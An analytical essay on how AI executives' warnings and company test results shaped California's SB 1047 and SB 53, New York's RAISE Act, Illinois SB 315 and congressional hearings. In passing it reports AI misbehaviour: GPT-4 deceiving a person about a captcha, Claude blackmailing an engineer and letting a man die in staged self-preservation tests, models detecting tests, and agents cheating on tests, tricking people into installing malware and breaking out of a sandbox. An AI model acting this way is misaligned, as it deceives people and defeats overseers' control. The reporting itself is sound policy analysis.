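Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collects objections from about twenty organizations and experts. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center compared the threat of perjury charges to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". Amendments in August replaced criminal penalties with civil ones. The group Freedom with AI called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by large companies whose models are closed to outsiders. OpenAI and Google, which sell such models, both opposed the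 bill, which weakens that charge.

Academic opponents of the bill disputed the evidence for the danger. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, with postdoctoral and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California, wrote that the bill would do broad damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". They criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and of tests meant to measure a model's capabilities.

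Quoting executives does not answer this objection, because they were forecasting too, and Amodei and Altman had both told the US Senate in 2023 how immature the tests were. The academics were therefore right that a developer would struggle to say precisely how risky its model was. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to say that a model is safe, and the bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced some of that evidence. Hinton and Bengio, both leading AI researchers, thought the danger was serious enough to justify legislation.

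Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill well-meaning in a commentary for Fortune but predicted that it would harm universities and small companies. She was particularly worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify. She argued that few people would risk building on one if its developer had to be able to shut down every copy. Staff had tried to address this in June by limiting the shutdown rule to models that the developer controls. Her wider concern was harder to dismiss, because a company that released its model openly could still be liable for harm that others did with a modified copy.

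Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She supported regulation against demonstrable risks but thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She also objected that it relied on technical guidance that federal agencies had not yet written.

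Later that month, Lofgren and seven other Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), they made the same argument but added "extreme misuse scenarios" to the hypothetical risks. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, separately called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Wiener described the members' argument as "bad-faith whataboutism" and said that members of Congress had never lobbied against one of his bills before.

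Lofgren was right that the harms were hypothetical in 2024, as the Assembly's own staff had said. That alone isn't a reason for a legislature to wait, since safety rules are meant to prevent harms before anyone can demonstrate them. How much a state should spend on prevention depends on how likely the harm is, and neither the extinction statement nor the employees' letter includes an estimate of that likelihood.

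The complaint that lawmakers were neglecting present harms was weaker in Sacramento than it might have been elsewhere. California's legislature was considering dozens of AI bills that session, and Newsom signed more than a dozen on specific, known risks in the month before he decided on SB 1047. SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, did not need to cover deepfakes because separate bills already did.

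### Companies that had warned and now lobbied

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. According to Brice, the company argued that Congress should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws, and predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener called the prediction a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based.

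Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied against the bill. Anthropic opposed an early version that would have let the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. After the August amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it still worried about overly broad enforcement and burdensome reporting. Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill.

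Supporters pointed out that these positions fit poorly with the warnings. In August William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees who had signed the June letter, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill was proposed. Wiener made the argument more carefully, replying to OpenAI that the bill asked large laboratories to test their models for catastrophic risk, as they had already committed to doing.

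Wiener's version is stronger because it relies on commitments, which are more specific than warnings. Altman could sign the extinction statement and oppose almost any law without contradicting himself, since the statement does not propose one. A company that promised the White House outside testing would find it harder to call a legal duty to test too burdensome. Wiener's version also applies to Meta, which had joined the White House commitments even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

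The companies replied that accepting a risk did not oblige them to accept a particular bill. A company could believe in the danger and still think the threshold was badly chosen, the liability too broad or the state legislature the wrong body to act. SB 1047 would also have let a court decide whether a company had done enough testing, with millions of dollars at stake, while a voluntary promise leaves that decision to the company.

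Anthropic's conduct shows that this reply can be sincere. The company objected to specific provisions and, after the legislature changed several of them, said the bill was probably worth having. Amodei told Newsom that it was "critical to have some framework for managing frontier AI systems", whether or not that framework was SB 1047.

OpenAI's version is less convincing. Its preference for a federal law was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked Congress for licensing. SB 1047 was milder than his proposal, since it would not have required a license to release a model. But Congress had passed no such law and seemed unlikely to do so soon, and OpenAI had already lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. By August 2024, critics could fairly ask which binding rule the company would accept.

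The inconsistency damages OpenAI's credibility as a critic of the bill, but it is not evidence that the bill was well designed. Li and the academic researchers had never signed a promise to the White House, and their objections about open models and unreliable tests needed an answer regardless of what the companies said.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1, as the privacy committee's staff recorded in June. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments removed several provisions that the industry disliked most.

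Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but in his message to the Senate he conceded nearly everything its supporters had used the warnings to prove (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

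Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. CalChamber's coalition had made almost the same point to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection implies that the state should regulate uses instead of models, whereas his objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones implies that it should cover more models. Regulating uses would do little about the harms that SB 1047 listed, and IBM's proposal to the US Senate had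 the same weakness.

His criticism of the threshold has more merit. Altman had warned the US Senate that any figure for computing power would need regular revision. The bill would have required a state agency to update the figure every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum cost, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

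Newsom did not mention the extinction statement, the employees' letter or any executive. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. By that standard, the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei counted for little, because they recorded informed people's fears rather than measurements. Newsom asked a small group of experts, including Li, to study the question, and their report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

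## State laws of 2025 and 2026: from executives' words to expert reports

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on evidence and science. Senator Wiener then used an expert report to write the next bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its findings cite the report and quote no executives. But much of the report's newest evidence came from what AI companies had published about their own models, so the law still depends partly on the companies' account of the danger.

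### What the experts took from the companies

Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047, led the governor's working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June. They recommended what they called "trust but verify", in which companies publish what they know about their models' risks and outsiders check it. They did not argue for or against any bill.

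They relied for their summary of the risks on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio. The experts found clear evidence of harms such as scams, bias and violations of privacy, but wrote that evidence was only gradually emerging for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

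One of the key findings in the international report is that "one major AI company" had raised its best model's biological risk rating from low to medium after new tests. In experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, an AI system had sometimes done better than human experts with internet access. Bengio and the other experts added that a real attempt would still take substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research was classified.

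The California group relied much more on companies when it described what had changed since the veto. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps", and gave examples from three of them. In February 2025, OpenAI reported medium risk for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and models acting on their own. In April, it said several biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

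These disclosures are better evidence than the extinction statement because they are about particular models that the companies had tested against thresholds. They also bear on Amodei's 2023 forecast to the Senate that AI might fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon by 2025 or 2026. By the spring of 2025, two companies thought their models might be getting close to giving novices serious help. But "on the cusp" and "could not rule out" do not mean that any novice had succeeded.

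The companies also designed most of these tests, set the thresholds and chose what to publish. Bommasani and colleagues knew this was a problem. They called current model testing "nascent and ad hoc" and warned that models can often detect when they are being tested. They recalled how tobacco and oil companies had misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did. They said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives, but used the history to argue for publication and independent checks.

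They also addressed the complaint that lawmakers should not act on harms nobody has seen. They argued that evidence can include prediction as well as observation, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison is a little generous, because physicists understand a bomb far better than anyone understands a frontier model. But the group also asked legislators to consider whether a model adds to the risks that people already accept from tools such as search engines. Legislators cannot answer that demanding question from the extinction statement, though they might be able to with a well-designed test.

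Companies remained an important source of evidence after SB 53 passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### An expert report in the findings

SB 1047 opened with four findings and cited no source for the danger. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the enacted text, has sixteen findings, and none names an executive or a company. In one, the legislature says the working group has "recommended sound principles". In another, it says the group's report and testimony at legislative hearings reflect advances in AI that could pose a catastrophic risk.

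Several findings repeat the working group's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature's version omits third-party evaluations but keeps the other two. Shortly before the final vote, legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

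In a cautious finding, the legislature declares that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A reader can trace that list through the California report to the international one, where experts linked it to evidence that was still emerging and that they interpreted differently. A judge reviewing the law could therefore see where the concern came from, which was not possible with SB 1047, but would also find that the working group had called the evidence inconclusive.

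The legislature also cited the companies' conduct, finding that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Wiener had made a similar argument for SB 1047 in 2024, and now it was in the text of a law. The companies' conduct is a sound basis for a duty to report, regardless of how likely a catastrophe is.

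The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

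Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

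SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas a company can comply with SB 53 by describing the risk and what it has done about it. The law therefore shifts very little of the burden of proof to the developer. This approach fits the available evidence fairly well, since the working group had recommended measures that would produce more evidence. A company may even meet the publication duty with a system card, the kind of document the group took its examples from.

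One clause could apply to executives' own statements about risk. It forbids frontier developers to make "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks their models pose or about how they manage those risks. A company might face a penalty if its chief executive assured the public that a model could not help make a weapon when the company's own tests suggested that it could. The clause could also apply to statements that exaggerate the danger, but it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect most forecasts.

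### Where the executives still appeared

Legislators still read about the executives before they voted. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a July hearing and updated it in September. They cited Altman's prediction that artificial general intelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, and said Amodei thought it might come sooner. Their source for Amodei was a web page that collected chief executives' predictions. They added that some experts doubted such "vaguely-defined milestones" were close or even attainable.

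In 2024, another committee's staff quoted the extinction statement in full and named four executives who had signed it. The 2025 analyses give the statement one sentence and name none of the signers. Staff wrote that loss of control was one of the concerns that led experts and heads of companies to sign. That is plausible, but the statement does not say so.

Staff gave more space to documents about particular models. They described a test from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 in which the model tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision. They also described an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 in which researchers told the model that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. In July they wrote that the model had blackmailed the engineer. In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on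 Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this to say that the model had "indicated an intent to blackmail", which is a fairer description of a staged test.

In his statement in the July analysis, Wiener relied on the working group instead of the companies. He said that the group's report emphasized "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", but he left out the word "unclear". The group had described the evidence as "unclear but growing". The bill's sponsors quoted the full phrase in a letter that appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

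In one sentence of their letter, the sponsors also repeated the old argument that large developers "themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks" and had voluntarily committed to addressing those risks. They now used this argument only to support a case based mainly on the working group's recommendations.

After the bill passed, Wiener's office gave more emphasis to the companies' admissions in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The office wrote that the most advanced AI companies acknowledged an increasing risk of catastrophic damage, and cited as support the working group's passage on the companies' own reporting. The release also quoted Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023. Russell said that the law required less of major AI companies than of sandwich shops, even though researchers and the companies' leaders agreed that AI could cause catastrophes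 in the near future.

This time one of those companies, Anthropic, supported Wiener's bill before the final vote. It told legislators that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Without the law, it argued, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so its support is evidence that a large developer found the duties acceptable, but not that they were strict enough.

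### Opponents quote the same report

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In their letter, they accepted that powerful models might cause catastrophic harm, a danger some opponents had called science fiction in 2024, and complained that the bill did not "fully address" it. They quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size might miss important companies, such as China's DeepSeek, because small firms can also build risky models.

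They described the report correctly. The legislature partly conceded the point in a finding that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need another law. But a rule that covered every capable model would have put the full set of duties on small firms, and the cost to such firms had been one of the main objections to SB 1047.

The groups also cited the report when they warned that detailed disclosures might help criminals or foreign adversaries. They objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also thought existing law protected whistleblowers adequately. This is their weakest point, because the working group had noted that those protections have a gap for dangerous but lawful conduct, which Helen Toner also described to the US Senate.

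Legislators made large concessions in September. Besides removing the audits, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who may include the outside testers who look for dangerous behavior. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, they also dropped a proposal to let the attorney general update the law's definitions. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

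*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement from the governor's office, described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued.

### New York and "Sam Altman is Right"

In New York, the sponsors of a similar bill quoted a chief executive directly. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. By the end of July, both houses had passed it and it was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

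At a Federal Reserve conference that month, Altman warned that people could use AI to make biological weapons. The sponsors responded on 31 July with a press release, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores: Sam Altman is Right* (New York State Senate, 2025). It quotes him as saying that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and that he had tried to "flash the warning lights" but "the world is not taking us seriously".

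The sponsors answered, "Sam Altman is right, the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." But the words they quoted from him don't mention regulation. Altman had said that a danger was growing and that people were ignoring it, and the sponsors themselves concluded that New York should pass a law. Their conclusion is reasonable, and it fits the warning better than many earlier attempts to turn an executive's words into a legal duty, because Altman was talking about biological weapons and the bill would make companies plan for that risk among others.

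The release is misleading about whether AI leaders supported the RAISE Act. The bill's sponsors wrote that "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us", just after accusing "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign against it. They did not name the companies involved or state OpenAI's position. OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, and it had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier. A reader who saw only the headline might well have assumed that Altman wanted the bill to pass.

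The sponsors also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, saying it had warned that "near-future" systems might lead to biological attacks and society losing control of AI. They did not mention that its authors disagreed about whether such dangers were years or decades away. In the same release, they quoted the California working group's statement that the chance to set up effective rules might not last, but did not name the group.

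Gounardes cited stronger evidence from OpenAI in another release on the New York State Senate's website. The company had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. This test result is more useful to a legislator than Altman's complaint about warning lights because outsiders can ask how OpenAI measured it.

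The bill that Hochul received was tougher than SB 53. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, and would have required them to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents. Staff of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Its penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have banned deploying models that pose a risk of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which lists duties and penalties but mentions no executive.

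Critics told New York's lawmakers that the bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy. As with SB 1047, critics could accept the warnings of catastrophe and still want Congress to write the rules. Worry about conflicting state laws also motivated the push in Washington to override them. That objection is weaker against a bill that resembles California's, because a company could reuse much of its compliance work in both states.

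Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Such follow-up bills are common in New York and are called chapter amendments. The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* identifies this one as A9449. The changes brought the law close to SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

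The sponsors presented the signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the signed version while asking for a federal law. By then New York had dropped the parts that most resembled SB 1047, so OpenAI's support in December is weak evidence that Altman would have backed the bill the sponsors were promoting in July.

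### Illinois and the request to slow down

Illinois went further on outside checks in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, led by Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener called it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, a kind of check that California's legislators had removed from SB 53.

On 3 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories also include Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen. The lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which none of the three laws requires. They asked the companies to negotiate the framework together, enable third parties to verify compliance, and cooperate in this way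 until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

As evidence, the lawmakers cited recent reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They quoted no executive. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) connects the statement to the news in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The argument differs from the one in "Sam Altman is Right" because the sponsors could point to something AI had done and no longer needed an executive to say that it might become dangerous.

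The announcement from Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, cites OpenAI's own assessment that its newly unveiled GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level on its scale of cybersecurity capability.

The lawmakers wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act. They added that such an agreement should not replace state, federal or international action, but their claim implies that their own laws were not enough. SB 53, for example, requires a company to report an intrusion that injures nobody only in narrow circumstances, such as when the model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

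OpenAI's leaders had floated a similar idea in May 2023, a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. The sponsors did not quote it, though doing so would have let them hold OpenAI to its own idea. They also did not explain who would choose the third parties, what would count as enough progress on safety, or how competitors could agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law. The statement has no legal force, so the companies were free to ignore it.

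The table compares the evidence for the three laws with what each requires.

| Law | Evidence cited in the text | Evidence cited around it | Duty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Working-group report, hearing testimony, companies' voluntary frameworks | International expert report, system cards, forecasts by Altman and Amodei, extinction statement | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days |
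| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None mentioned in the published summary | Altman's remarks of July 2025, OpenAI's biology tests, both expert reports | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | None mentioned by its sponsors in September 2026 | After enactment, reports of misconduct by AI agents | Undergo third-party safety audits |

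## Congress in 2025: preemption and the charge of fear-mongering

In May 2025, two years after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous". California and New York had not yet passed their laws on frontier models, and some members of Congress wanted to block such laws through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Both sides cited company heads' forecasts. By October, a White House official was accusing Anthropic of spreading fear for profit.

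### Altman's new answer on government approval

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the hearing on 8 May to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could help the United States dominate the industry, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman testified with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft.

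The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the official record of the hearing. In his opening statement, Cruz complained that President Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque". He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism, but he did not mention that the first witness had once asked for a licensing agency.

Cruz later said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a "DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that registers cars. In fact, both houses had passed the bill by wide margins before the governor vetoed it. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

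"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He argued that the best models depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these could let other countries' products win. He was also nervous about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out what they should be. Su and Smith agreed.

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release, so Cruz was attacking something stricter than the European law. His target was much closer to the license Altman had proposed in 2023, which an agency could refuse or revoke. Altman had told Senator Hirono that licenses were meant only for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That limit would not explain why he had since dropped the license, because in his written testimony for the 2025 hearing he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in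 January 2029.

No senator read his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency back to him, but journalists and commentators compared it with his new position. Fortune (2025) recalled the proposal but acknowledged that the new hearing was about competition with China. Peter Wildeford compared the two positions and asked, "What changed?" in comments quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

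Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But as he had learned more about how the world works, he said, "I am more afraid that it could go too far." He added that airline passengers do not think about doing the safety testing themselves. This is an odd comparison for an opponent of prior approval, since passengers can trust an aircraft partly because a regulator has certified it. In 2023 Altman had cited air travel to the Senate as an industry where licensing was normal.

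Senators did quote other remarks by Altman. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled Altman telling him in a private meeting that AI could eliminate more than 70 percent of jobs. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to Altman's recent view that government should respond to privacy problems as they emerge, and argued that biased algorithms were already doing harm. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about "the singularity", which Altman described as the point when AI tools help create their own successors. Altman said he felt small next to it and that people should approach it with "humility and some caution", but Fetterman did not ask what caution would require of OpenAI.

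In their written questions, senators used Altman's past statements more pointedly. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman of his prediction that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general, and asked whether the law should ban that. In 2023 Altman had given persuasion as an example of a capability that could bring a model under a licensing law. In his reply to Wicker, he wrote about the "freedom to learn" and OpenAI's guardrails, and did not say whether he favored a ban.

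Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made to the Biden White House and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Altman wrote that the company "remains committed" to the Seoul promises, but on the White House ones he wrote only that it "continues to prioritize" safe development. Wicker had learned little by quoting a forecast, but Schatz found out which commitments Altman would reaffirm and which he preferred to avoid addressing directly.

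With the word "disastrous", the industry's best-known executive had endorsed Cruz's case against approval. After the hearing, Cruz said that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). By September 2026, however, he was reportedly negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, 2026).

### Loss of control before a House committee

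On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Despite that theme, its members asked much more about loss of control than the Commerce Committee had. The transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of the last humans fighting a rogue army of machines. He then showed a poster quoting a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". "Rather than building bunkers," he said, "we should be building safer AI." He said nobody should release a system, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, he added, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that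 apply to people.

Krishnamoorthi used the quotation to justify placing the full burden of proof on developers, but it was weak support because the remark was second-hand and it was not clear from the poster what the bunker was meant to protect people from. Minutes later, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, said that the architects of these systems were "purchasing remote bunkers", although the report on the poster was only about a wish to build one.

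Beall said that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time" toward superintelligence. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for the risks of losing control of them and of their use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted narrow talks with China about limiting the risk.

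The company witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He expected "powerful AI" to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data center. He told the committee about the test in which Claude had resorted to blackmail, and said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He stressed that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world.

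Krishnamoorthi pressed Clark on a harsher version of the scenario, in which Anthropic had told an AI called Alex that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had saved itself and "essentially" killed him, and he asked whether that was correct. Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models into edge cases, that they sometimes take actions the company then has to study, and that it publishes the research. When Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," Clark replied, "Correct."

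In that exchange Krishnamoorthi confronted a company with its own experiment rather than its warnings. Clark could not reinterpret the result as Altman had reinterpreted his 2015 sentence about humanity's survival. But Clark conceded only that a model had done something lethal in a fictional setting, and neither man discussed how often it had done so or how likely such a situation was outside the laboratory. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, also asked about the blackmail test. After Clark explained how safety testing might help, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

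Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. She asked whether Americans should also worry about China or Russia losing control of their own systems. Her question complicates the argument that the danger is a reason to race, because if AI systems may escape control, winning the race only decides which country's system does so first.

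Clark answered that America had to win and also "get safety right". He wanted stronger controls on exports of AI chips to China, and more federal capacity to test models for national security risks and for behavior like the blackmail. He said of the risk that models might act against their creators' intentions, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He did not explain why the risk was manageable at home, and Anthropic's own test results gave some reason to doubt that it was.

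### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the same witnesses about a moratorium that Congress was then debating. The moratorium, part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. In May, Cruz had called the idea a "10-year learning period" and asked his four witnesses whether they would support it or some other form of preemption. He cited the 1990s moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent.

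Altman replied that he was not sure what a learning period was, but that a single, light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He had earlier told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, which would slow companies down at the wrong moment. Smith wanted the federal government to lead, especially on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He had warned against approval requirements an hour or two earlier, so he presumably meant reviews that could not block a release.

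Amodei opposed the moratorium in a June opinion article for The New York Times. He called its motives "understandable", because a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome or weaken the country against China, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. But he thought it was "far too blunt an instrument" that would keep state legislators from acting and create no national plan. He relied mainly on a forecast, quoted in Fortune, that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also cited the blackmail test, as summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*. He wanted federal transparency standards instead of a moratorium.

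He used the forecast soundly, because his argument required only that the future of AI be uncertain. He did not have to predict extinction, or even claim that any particular state law was good. Someone who thinks Amodei's two-year forecast is far too short can still see the danger in forbidding 50 legislatures to act for a decade, whatever happens.

Supporters of preemption could start from the same forecast and reach the opposite conclusion. If a transformative technology is a year or two away, delays caused by conflicting state rules do the most harm now, and the country that gets there second loses the most. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst who testified beside Clark, warned that the United States could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down. Clark told LaHood that truly transformative technology would arrive by the end of 2026, and used that date to argue for a federal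 framework.

Beall's answer to LaHood falls between these positions. He accepted that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but said that polls showed the public wanted federal guardrails. Ideally, he wanted both federal rules and preemption, whereas the moratorium would have removed the states' powers without putting a federal standard in their place. He also argued that light regulation of nuclear power may have led to an accident and then to an overreaction that deprived the country of much of its nuclear energy. On that view, a company that wants light rules in ten years should accept some rules now.

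The Senate voted the provision down by 99 to 1, too large a margin for Amodei's article to explain. LaHood had argued for state action on the grounds of consumer protection and citizens' safety, which many senators could support without any view on superintelligence. Amodei's objection is better evidence of the position of Anthropic, which publicly differed from the companies at Cruz's hearing, than of the senators' reasons.

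### The charge that Anthropic profits from fear

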